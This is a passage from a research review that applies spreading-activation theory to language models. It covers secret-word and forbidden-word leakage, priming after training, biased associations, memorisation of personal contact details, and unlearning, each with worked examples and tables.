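| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Results well below 50% also reveal the secret, because a guesser that is reliably wrong is responding to something in the story. With the stronger instruction, models wrote about subjects far from the secret, so the other story looked like the better match. When told to avoid *patience*, Claude Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was *lighthouse*.

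Spreading activation can explain why a story drifts towards the secret word, but not why it drifts away. Avoidance needs a second process, like the deliberate expectation in Neely's experiments, that uses the associations to steer the story away from the word. When the researchers only told the models what their word was, the guesser was right 97–100% of the time for four of the five models they tested this way. Adding the instruction not to reveal the word reduced this by 20–27 percentage points for three of them, but made no difference for Claude Opus.

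The theory also predicts that leaks are more common when a prompt leaves many choices open. A story requires a setting, characters and events, and the secret word can influence each choice. Short jokes showed no leakage, and Claude Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

In another condition, Holtzman and West told models to focus on a decoy word. For Llama 4, the guesser's success with the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%. This looks like limited capacity, with one concept reducing the other's activation. As further evidence, they report that in 75 trials where the guesser tried to name the word, it named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. This evidence is weak because independent leaks would be expected to produce both in only one or two trials (12 × 9 / 75 = 1.44).

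#### When the forbidden word itself appears

A model can also simply write a word it was told to avoid. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt includes an instruction to avoid it. If so, the instruction primes the model to mention that topic.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a word it has been told not to use. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as *Paris* for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. The model used the word more often when the original association was stronger. It did so in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

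The instruction not to use a word raised that word's probability in about one in six prompts. It did so in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13% of the others. Some of this difference comes from how the prompts were grouped, because a model that breaks the rule must have given the word a high probability. The clearest cases of priming were 62 failures on words that had been unlikely before the instruction, which raised their probability by 0.41 on average. Most failures happened because the instruction did too little to weaken an answer that was already strong. In the last layers, the MLPs pushed towards the forbidden word while attention pushed against it, and in failures the MLPs pushed harder.

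In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) claim a more general rebound. They gave nine open models an instruction of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. The rebound was strongest when that text was on a related subject. But their main measure compares this probability with the probability of X after the same instruction and much more text. Rana's comparison with and without the instruction is better evidence, because this measure cannot separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of having just read it.

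### Do larger models leak more?

If leakage depends on associations learned in training, a model too small to learn many of them should leak less. Smilga tested this on four Qwen2.5 instruct models, using the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The table gives the models' Leak-Rates.

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
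|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The smallest model leaked least in three of the four columns, but the 3-billion model usually leaked more than the 7-billion one. Smilga found that the 3-billion model often repeated the concept. For example, after a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The two smallest models tended to give the same answer whatever colour the prompt mentioned. A model cannot leak if the first sentence doesn't affect its answer, so some of the increase with size may reflect better use of context rather than richer associations.

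In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here" before prompts such as "Her passion is", and used a classifier to check whether the tone of the output shifted to match. They found the opposite trend for emotional tone, with larger models shifting less often than smaller ones in the same family. Negative sentences had more effect than positive ones.

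Holtzman and West found that leakage of secret words increased sharply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not detectably leak the secret into their stories, but with the 70-billion model the guesser was right 84% of the time. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the guesser's accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Yet the 8-billion Llama 3 Instruct model had a Leak-Rate of 78.1% on Gonen and colleagues' prompts, so no single relation between size and leakage fits all of these results. Small models clearly have the associations, but may not retain an instruction over several paragraphs.

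#### Irrelevant numbers

Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude models with cues that had even less to do with the question. The prompt began with five examples of someone thinking of a number, then asked for 20 historical or fictional dinner party guests. Some sets of numbers were associated with luck, emergencies or science fiction, and one consisted of codes that extremists use. Abram ran each set 100 times and counted the dark or authoritarian guests.

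The numbers had no visible effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose dark figures more often, and after the extremist codes, a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, shifted in the same direction, but only a quarter to half as much.

Associations with the numbers cannot explain all of this. Every set of examples, even lucky numbers, made Sonnet's lists darker than they were with no examples. When the examples were nonsense words, Sonnet produced more nonsense instead of choosing guests in about 40% of its responses. The format of the examples therefore has its own effect, and only the additional shift caused by extremist codes, compared with random numbers, is due to meaning.

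Abram argues that Haiku resisted because it lacks the rich cultural associations of the larger models, but did not measure those associations. Haiku may have them and give them little weight when it chooses guests. Prompting each model to list its associations with the numbers would be a first check. Opus also fits the argument poorly, since the most capable model should have at least as many associations as Sonnet. Abram suggests Opus may discount the irrelevant examples or have stronger safeguards.

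### Priming after training on a new text

An association can also spread from a text that the model learned in training, even when that text is not in the prompt. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one unusual text at a time. One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also applied the word to sand and human skin.

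The researchers wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of Gemini. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods, and the model saw it in 20 to 40 consecutive training steps alongside ordinary text. They then measured how much likelier the keyword had become in unrelated prompts on the same theme:

priming score = average of (P_after / P_before)

P_before and P_after are the keyword's probabilities before and after training, and the score is the average of P_after / P_before over the test prompts. As a made-up example, if the probability of *vermilion* rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 in one prompt and from 0.0002 to 0.004 in another, the ratios are 100 and 20, and the score is 60. Prompts on other themes showed much less priming.

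Priming could be predicted before training. The best of several predictors was the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the new text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Among texts with the same keyword, the pattern can't be explained by tiny starting probabilities inflating the ratio, because these texts share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities.

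Sun and colleagues also tested whether surprise causes the priming. They took the 48 texts with the strongest effects and rewrote them so that intermediate steps led up to the keyword, which made it less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two families, while the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 even more, by a median of 96%, with little loss of memorisation.

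Practice raises base-level activation in ACT-R, which could explain why *vermilion* comes up in other questions about colours, but not why surprising texts have more effect. A distributed explanation fits somewhat better. Training changes a model's parameters more when the model gave the next token a low probability, and some of those parameters also affect its answers to other questions about colours. If this explanation were complete, priming should increase as the model memorises the text. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say that they still do not understand the mechanism.

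The relation between surprise and priming was much weaker when each text was in the prompt instead of the training data, so leakage from a prompt is not a reliable guide to how newly trained facts will spread.

### The missing link to enrichment

No published study appears to relate the Leak-Rate to the attributes rate or any other measure of enrichment, so the prediction that more enrichment brings more unintended associations remains untested.

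In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention a concept and trained probes to detect that concept in the model's representations. At the last token of the prompt, the concept was easiest to detect in the first few layers and harder to detect after that. When the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it, it stayed detectable in later layers. The probes also worked when the instruction described the concept without naming it, so they were detecting more than the word itself. The model's outputs avoided the forbidden concept, but its meaning still measurably influenced them.

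This shows that a concept can be active inside a model and affect an answer that never mentions it. However, the probes tested only for the forbidden concept, and a test of enrichment would need to count how many other associations that concept had activated.

The existing leakage prompts would make such a test fairly easy. For the prompt "He likes koalas", researchers could check whether *eucalyptus* is among the top tokens for the representation of *koalas*. If enrichment causes leakage, models should write about eucalyptus more often when it is among those tokens, and cancelling the contribution of the early MLPs at *koalas* should reduce how often they do so. Cancelling that contribution may also damage the rest of the word's representation, so a fair comparison would remove only the direction for *eucalyptus*.

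## Whether associative spread predicts biased and private associations

An association between koalas and eucalyptus is harmless, but similar associations could lead a model to suggest a woman for a secretarial job or to follow a stranger's name with a phone number. If spreading activation explains such outputs, measures of association should predict which biases and private details appear. There is some evidence that they predict biases. For private details, much of what looked like association has turned out to be the model reciting memorized text or guessing.

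### Spreading activation on a network of answers

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used spreading activation to measure stereotypes in people and in three models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a large set of word associations. People and models had responded to about 12,000 cue words, such as *dog*, with three words that came to mind, 100 times per cue word.
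2. Build one network from people's answers and one from each model's. The weight of a link is the number of times one word came up in response to the other. Links that came up only once are left out.
3. Activate a prime such as *woman*, giving it as many units of activation as the network has nodes.
4. Let the activation spread. At each step, every node keeps half of its activation and divides the other half among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. The number of steps is twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words that are furthest apart.
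5. Read the activation of target words such as *doctor*, then start again with *man* and compare.

Each node divides a fixed amount of activation among its associates according to their relative strength, as in Anderson's later model of the fan effect, so a word with many associates passes less to each.

A made-up network of four words in a ring shows how a bias appears. *Woman* and *doctor* each link to *man* and *nurse*, and all the weights are equal. Activation spreads for four steps, twice the network's diameter. The table starts with 4 units of activation at *woman*.

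| Step | *woman* | *man* | *nurse* | *doctor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

In step 2, for example, *man* and *nurse* each pass 0.25 to *doctor*. The ring is symmetrical, so starting from *man* would leave *doctor* at 1 instead of 0.875. This difference of 0.125 counts as a gender bias.

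The difference was 1 after the first step and halved with each later step. In any connected network with these rules, activation eventually settles at levels that depend only on the total weight of each word's links, whatever the prime was. The number of steps therefore matters, and words with many strong links end up highly active after any prime. Abramski and colleagues rescale the activation levels to correct for this.

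For gender, they used five pairs of primes, such as *mother* and *father*, and 50 stereotypical adjectives, such as *compassionate* and *forceful*. All four networks showed stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. Stereotypes about women were stronger than those about men in Mistral and Haiku, and weaker in Llama 3. Some words were exceptions, such as *courageous*, which Haiku's network linked more closely to *female* than to *male*. The effect sizes come from a test that ranks the differences, so, like the Leak-Rate, they mainly reflect how consistent a tendency is rather than how large it is.

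In both the human network and Haiku's, the path from *feminine* to *forceful* was longer than the path from *feminine* to *compassionate*. The longer path ran through words about sex in the human network, but not in Haiku's.

The models' biases only partly matched human ones. To measure attitudes to groups, Abramski and colleagues tested whether a group's name mostly activated words that people rate as pleasant or unpleasant. *African* had comparatively unpleasant associations in all four networks. *Muslim* had unpleasant associations in the human network but pleasant ones in the models' networks, and in Mistral and Llama 3 they were more pleasant than those of *Christian*. Associations differed by sexual orientation in all three models' networks but hardly at all in the human network. Abramski and colleagues suggest that training meant to reduce bias may have overcorrected.

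Their results for political parties depend on how they rescaled the activation. With the method they used for the other comparisons, the human network linked *Republican* more strongly than *Democrat* to all eight emotions tested, including joy and sadness. They switched to another method, partly because it assigned opposite emotions to opposite parties, as a theory of emotion predicts. The result therefore isn't evidence that people's associations follow this pattern. For gender and pleasantness, the two methods gave similar results.

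In all these experiments, the researchers simulated the spread in software, on a network they had built from a model's answers. As with the networks that Kinney built from Gemini's answers, this does not show that the model itself uses such a network. Earlier studies found that activation levels from such simulations correlate with people's reaction times, but that supports the simulation only as a description of human priming. Abramski and colleagues did not compare their scores with biased decisions, and they say it is uncertain how well the networks predict behaviour in areas such as recruitment or healthcare.

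### Associations, definitions and categories

Many psychologists distinguish between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *the role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) asked whether the knowledge behind deliberate thinking contains fewer stereotypes. They kept the association networks for people, Mistral and Llama 3 as a stand-in for System 1, and added two networks for each as a stand-in for System 2. One links a word to the words in its definition, and the other links it to its synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower categories. For example, *doctor* links to *hospital* in the association network, *medicine* in the definition network and *physician* in the network of synonyms and categories.

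Linking words through their definitions should weaken stereotypes because being a doctor has nothing to do with being a man. Suppose *woman*, *man*, *nurse* and *doctor* each link only to *person*, which appears in all their definitions. The network has five nodes and again a diameter of two. After four steps, *doctor* has 0.55 units of activation whether the initial 5 units start at *woman* or *man*. This network doesn't have the ring's bias, though activation spreads by the same rules.

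As expected, stereotypes in the human networks were strongest in the association network and much weaker in the other two, across 172 target words about character traits, home and career, art and science, and professions. The models showed no consistent pattern. For example, in Llama 3's definitions, words for stereotypically male traits were closer to the male primes, but words for stereotypically male professions were closer to the female ones.

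The models' association and category networks also overlapped so much that merging them lost little information, whereas all three human networks were distinct. When asked for the opposite of *chair*, which has none, the models tended to give an associated word such as *table*.

The comparison between people and models is uneven because the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the "human" definitions and categories came from WordNet, a database that specialists compiled. Bias may be lower in the WordNet data because lexicographers write carefully, rather than because people think with fewer stereotypes when they deliberate. WordNet's categories also had a bias of their own, in that both *nurse* and *doctor* tended to be closer to the male primes, possibly because one sense of *man* is humankind. The study does show that the same rules for spreading activation can produce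 more or less bias depending on which links the network contains. Anyone using the method to predict a model's behaviour would first have to know which kind of knowledge the model uses for the task.

### Do associations predict biased decisions?

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats word associations, generated text and decisions as three separate places where bias can appear, so bias in one does not prove bias in another. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the connection between associations and decisions in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

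They began with GPT-4, which looked unbiased on existing tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, for instance, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then devised a test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys and tend to be faster when a stereotypical pair shares a key. In the version for language models, the prompt gives two names or group labels and a list of words, and the model assigns one of the labels to each word. The score is

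bias = (share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to *girl* or *boy*. Five of the seven subjects it gave to *girl* were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to *boy* were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With *black* and *white* as the labels, GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to *black* and all eight pleasant words to *white*, for a score of 1.

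Bai and colleagues tested eight models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes. On average, the models showed bias for 19 of them. They then asked the models to make decisions that matched the word lists. In one, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and chose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Julia for weddings. The decisions also showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the associations.

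GPT-4's association score also predicted its decisions. An increase of 1 in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues' study is the best evidence that a model's associations predict its biased decisions, but it doesn't establish that the associations cause the decisions. The study put the association test and the decision task in the same prompt so that each score could be paired with a decision. GPT-4 therefore had its own list of associations in its context when it decided, and may have stayed consistent with that list. This is a real possibility because Ren and Wang found that most of the repetition priming in base models came from having the earlier answer available. Bai and colleagues also point out that the decisions closely mirrored the association test, which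 may make the connection look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

Larger models tended to have stronger biased associations, but the bias in their decisions seemed unrelated to size. Something other than association strength must affect how biased their decisions are.

The form of the question is one such factor. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it had to assign two people to two roles. This fits the prediction that associations surface more easily when a prompt has no single obvious answer, since either assignment of Julia and Ben would be acceptable. Another explanation, from Bai and colleagues, is that training models on people's choices between pairs of answers may amplify bias in comparisons.

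#### Embeddings predict less well

Researchers can also measure bias from embeddings, for example by checking whether the vector for *Julia* is closer to those for household words than the vector for *Ben* is. Such measures often fail to predict what a model does. Abramski and colleagues cite several studies in which bias inside a model did not reliably match bias in how it performed tasks. Bai and colleagues found that embedding bias did predict GPT-4's decisions, but less well than word associations did. The two measures correlated at only 0.36 across individual prompts, but averaging the prompts for each stereotype raised the correlation to 0.72.

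The comparison was not quite fair, because GPT-4's own embeddings were not available and Bai and colleagues used two separate OpenAI embedding models instead. They repeated the analysis with an open Llama 3 model, whose internal representations they could read, and word associations again predicted decisions better. A measure based on a model's answers has an advantage in predicting its other answers, because training that discourages bias affects both. It is also further from the mechanism, so predicting decisions well doesn't show that it measures activation inside the model.

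#### Bias that associations don't explain

Models can sometimes counteract their associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some implicit bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked afterward whether it could be wrong. GPT-4 had largely failed to notice such biases when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers. These results suggest that a second process can override an association, as deliberate expectation did in Neely's experiment. If so, a test that measures only associations would overestimate the bias of a model that reasons first.

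Associative spread could also fail to predict biases that don't come from training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases while they try out options and learn from the results. For example, a hiring system that happened to do well with its first few candidates from one group might keep choosing that group, even if no stereotype favoured it.

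### Three ways to reveal private information

A language model can reveal something private in three ways, and spreading activation is not equally relevant to all of them:

- **Reciting:** the prompt contains text that came just before a private detail in the training data, and the model continues it word for word.
- **Linking:** the prompt contains only a person's name or another fact about them, and the model produces the detail without the original text.
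- **Inferring:** the model, or someone studying its output, works out a trait from indirect clues, such as a person's religion from the food they avoid. The trait need not appear anywhere in the training data.

Linking a person to a detail is most like retrieval in spreading activation theory, because activation would have to pass from the person to the detail. Reciting a detail requires only a familiar sequence of words. Inferring a trait could involve convergence, in which several weak clues each activate the same trait.

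Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) introduced the distinction between the first two, which they call memorisation and association, in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They used 3,238 names with matching email addresses and left out Enron's own addresses, because those follow an obvious pattern. The table gives results for the largest model (2.7 billion parameters). For prompts that included the domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), it also shows how well a simple rule could guess the address from standard patterns.

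| What the prompt contained | Model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 8.80% | |
| The name, in an ordinary sentence | 0.03% | |
| The name, laid out like an email header | 1.24% | |
| The name and the domain | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| The name, the domain and five other addresses there | 37.06% | 46.85% |

The model recited addresses much more often than it linked them to names. Even the 1.24% recovered with the email header may be mostly recitation. A shorter version of the header with the same name recovered no addresses, although a link between the person and the address should have worked equally well with both. Huang and colleagues also tried the longer header with addresses that were not in the training data, and the model guessed 0.19% of them correctly.

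In the last two rows, adding a second cue raised the model's success from almost nothing to 11.77%, apparently mostly because the model could then guess the address. Someone who knows that Jane Doe works at a company can guess jane.doe@ followed by its domain, and the rule did better than the model without having memorised anything. The increase is therefore weak evidence that cues converge on a stored fact. To test that, researchers need details that nobody could guess from the cues.

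### How often a name and a detail appear together

*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to models with up to 20 billion parameters. When the prompt was the email header, the smallest model recovered 0.21% of addresses and the largest recovered 3.31%. The largest model's figure fell to 2.09% when cases in which the prompt and answer matched the training text exactly were excluded. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the largest model got only one of 3,294 addresses right. Its best result for phone numbers was 0.81%.

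Shao and colleagues also measured how easy each association should be to learn. They counted how often a name and an address appeared near each other in the training data and gave closer pairs more weight. A pair within 10 characters counts as 1, a pair 10 to 20 characters apart counts as 0.5, and the weight falls to 0.05 at 100 to 200 characters. A pair that appeared four times within 10 characters and twice at 10 to 20 would score 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.

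Accuracy rose with this score, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the score, and accuracy eventually stopped rising. Accuracy at a given score also depended on the kind of information. At a score of about 10, a model with 6 billion parameters got more than 30% of general facts right, such as the country a city is in, but less than 5% of email addresses. An email address consists of several tokens that must all be correct, whereas the answer to a general question is often a single token.

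The score measures the strength of one link. It leaves out the other facts the model has learned about the person, so it can't test the fan effect, and it doesn't require activation to spread. Under almost any theory, a model should learn a pair better the more often the pair appears in training. So before attributing a leak to rich associations, researchers have to check that the detail didn't just appear next to the person's name many times.

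### Cues that contain the answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of contact details come from clues in the prompt. They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

For example, if the answer is the phone number 5550142 and the prompt contains the fax number 5550143, the numbers share six digits in a row, so the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86.

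Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that came before each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 for correct answers and 0.18 for incorrect ones. When they counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

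Prompts without the original text, which test linking, recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses and less than 0.01% of phone numbers. Some of these prompts included two of a person's three details and others included all three, so comparing them is a rough test of convergence. In the largest model, prompts with all three details produced 91 correct email addresses and prompts with two produced 81, but in the next largest model the counts were 42 and 72. For phone numbers, which are harder to guess, the largest model had 12 successes with all three details and none with two. This fits the theory, but 12 successes among tens of thousands of people are too few to support it, especially since some may be lucky guesses based on the added detail.

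Luo and colleagues require success at low overlap before concluding that a model has memorised something. This is a sensible safeguard against guessing, but it can miss real memorisation, such as a memorised address that happens to contain its owner's name. Comparing people in the training data with similar people outside it, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Developers of newer models report low rates too. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, the models reproduced less than 0.1% of the training text tested. About 0.00026% of this memorised text contained lower-severity personal information, and none contained the most sensitive kind. These averages are weak evidence of what a determined attacker with several facts about one person could extract, or of what the larger models of 2026 would reveal.

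### Information inside a model and information in its output

Inferring a person's trait doesn't require the model to have memorised anything about them. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied this using hospital notes that Llama 3.1 8B summarised. A hospital might store the model's representations of the notes for a search system and give access to people who aren't allowed to read the notes. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a patient's recorded race from two such representations: that of the prompt's last token and the average over all tokens. The prompt did not include the race field from the patient's record. The five groups were equal in size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

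They then trained the model so that its last-token representation would reveal less about race while its summaries remained useful. Another classifier predicted race from the summaries. The table shows how often the classifiers were right.

| What the classifier saw | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the last token | about 23% | about 20% |
| Average representation of all tokens | about 32% | about 32% |
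| The summary | 30.6% | 29.9% |

The training removed almost all detectable information about race from the last token, but not from the average across tokens. The summaries still revealed race about as much as before, because the model can also draw on earlier tokens as it writes. Finding little information about race at one token therefore doesn't guarantee that the output won't reveal it. The attributes rate has the same limitation, since it is measured at one token of a subject's name.

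Information inside a model does not necessarily reach its output. The probes here are classifiers trained on 20,000 labelled examples to predict race from the model's representations. They show that someone with access to the representations could infer race, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text.

The classifier guessed race 29.8% of the time from summaries written by clinicians, so its 30% accuracy on the model's summaries is not a sign of unwanted association in the model. The clues are probably in the medical facts themselves, some of which any accurate summary would repeat. But one attempt to prevent bias did bring race into the text. When the instructions asked the model to be neutral about demographics, 46% of the summaries included general terms such as "race" or "racial identity", much as telling someone to avoid a word can bring it to mind.

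### Strength of association is not breadth

Most of this evidence concerns the strength of a single association. Bai and colleagues measure how strongly a group is associated with a stereotype, and Shao and colleagues measure how often a name appears near an address. None of these studies measured breadth, the number of associations that a cue activates, for the same people or groups about whom biases or private details leaked.

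The association networks allow a rough check of whether broader associations go with stronger stereotypes. On average, a word has 28 links in Llama 3's network, 26 in the human one, 20 in Mistral's and 8 in Haiku's. If breadth increased stereotypes, Haiku should have the weakest, but Mistral does. Four networks are too few to settle the question, and the number of links is a doubtful measure of breadth because it also depends on how varied a model's answers are. The theory also doesn't clearly predict that more links mean more bias, because each additional link takes activation from the others.

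For private information, larger models recovered more addresses, and they probably also have more associations. But larger models are better at memorising text and at recognising an email header, so we can't use model size to measure how broad a model's associations are.

Researchers could test the fan effect by training a model on facts about invented people, with equal practice for every fact. If each person also had a random phone number, the same test could cover private information. Researchers could ask for the number using one, two or three of the person's details, and measure enrichment at the name in the same prompts. Invented people left out of the training data would show how often the model gives the right number by chance. To study bias, researchers could measure a model's associations with many groups in one set of conversations and its decisions about those groups in another,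 so that the model could not copy its decisions from an earlier list of associations. They should also compare simulated spreading activation with the weight of the direct link alone. If the simulation predicts decisions no better than the direct link does, there is no need to assume that activation spreads.

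## Whether well-connected facts survive unlearning

A company whose model links someone's name to a private phone number may try to remove the link by unlearning. Spreading activation theory predicts that the number will be harder to remove if many cues lead to it (convergence), and easier if the model links the person to many other facts (fan). In the most direct test of the theory so far, connections seemed to protect facts from one unlearning method but not from another. Other studies have examined whether a fact's frequency, its popularity or the parts of the model that produce it predict how hard it is to remove.

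### Two ways to remove Harry Potter

Shah and Le (2025), in *The Limits of Obliviate*, reasoned from ACT-R that densely connected facts should resist unlearning, because closing one route to a fact leaves others open. Their first version covered one unlearning method and one subject, the Harry Potter novels. The 2026 revision, with Hu as a third author, added a second method and a second subject, US senators. The models were Meta's open models OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

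One method, which we can call replacement training, comes from Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). It has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the novels.
2. Compare the copy's predictions with the original's. Tokens that the extra training made more likely are probably specific to the novels.
3. Train the original model to predict generic tokens in those places instead.

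After this treatment, Eldan and Russinovich's model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

The other method is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training on the forget set, with a penalty that protects other outputs. Training lowers the quantity

loss = −E + 0.1 × D

Here E is the model's prediction error on the forget set, and a larger E lowers the loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's and is 0 if they are the same. The penalty on D is fairly weak. If E rises by 3, the loss falls unless D rises by 30 or more.

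Both methods left the models with 93–95% of their general ability. Gradient ascent reduced recall on direct questions by 27 to 42 percentage points. Replacement training reduced recall by 5 to 30 points. It hardly worked for senators in the two largest models, where recall fell by only 5 and 8 points.

### What the entanglement score counts

Shah and Le measured knowledge entanglement with a network of people, places, objects and events. For the novels, it had 1,296 of these entities and 35,922 links between entities that appear in the same chapter. (The term has another meaning in *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, where it refers to a model forgetting other things along with the forget set.) Each prompt gets a score:

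score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

The sum is over the entities in the prompt. freq(n) is the number of times entity n appears in the prompt, and hops(n) is the number of links from n to the nearest of a few central entities.

Suppose Harry is the only central entity, and a prompt names Harry, Hermione and a minor character once each. Hermione is one link from Harry, and the minor character is two links away. The score is 0.85⁰ + 0.85¹ + 0.85² = 1 + 0.85 + 0.7225, or about 2.57. If the prompt also named Ron, who is one link from Harry, the score would rise to about 3.42.

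Every name in a prompt is a cue, so the score is closer to convergence than to fan. It is only a rough measure of convergence, because it counts links to central characters rather than links to the answer. A question about what Hermione's parents do for a living would score higher if it also mentioned Voldemort, even though he has no connection to the answer, dentistry. Shah and Le defined eight other measures, but all of them use only the entities in the prompt and the links between them. None of the nine counts how many facts there are about Hermione, so the study does not test the fan effect.

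Distance also affects the score less than the formula suggests. The average entity in the novels has about 55 links, so most are probably within two links of a central character. Each mention of an entity that close adds between 0.72 and 1, so the score is little more than a count of names.

### The correlation changes sign

GPT-4 rewrote each of 300 prompts with three framings: an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority. Three small OpenAI models then judged what share of each response was factual, and Shah and Le used this share to measure recall. Before computing correlations, they removed score differences between the framings, so the results compare prompts with the same framing.

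| | Correlation between score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After replacement training | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The signs were the same within each framing. The score accounted for 15–26% of the variation in recall before unlearning and at most 6% after gradient ascent.

After replacement training, prompts with more connected names still bring out more, but the correlation is weaker than it was before unlearning. If connections protected facts, unlearning should have removed mainly the poorly connected ones, and the difference between high and low scores should have grown, but it shrank. The remaining correlation may just be left over from the original pattern, in models that replacement training changed only partly, rather than evidence for the theory.

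The first version of the study reported the opposite trend, and its figures are unreliable. Its table shows stronger correlations after unlearning in all four models. For one measure in Llama 2 7B, the correlation rises from −0.02 to 0.84 in the table but falls from 0.837 to −0.017 in the text. If the table's before and after columns are swapped, it agrees with the revision.

Shah and Le attribute the negative correlation after gradient ascent to shared parameters. On their account, replacement training teaches the model new outputs but leaves most of its connections in place, whereas gradient ascent changes the parameters that hold the facts. Well-connected facts share many of these parameters, so suppressing one fact also damages its neighbours. A prompt that names several of these facts therefore relies on the most damaged part of the model.

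This is a distributed explanation, and the fan equation predicts no such damage to neighbouring facts. If Shah and Le are right about shared parameters, their result is evidence against spreading activation as an explanation of what gradient ascent does.

### Rewriting the prompts

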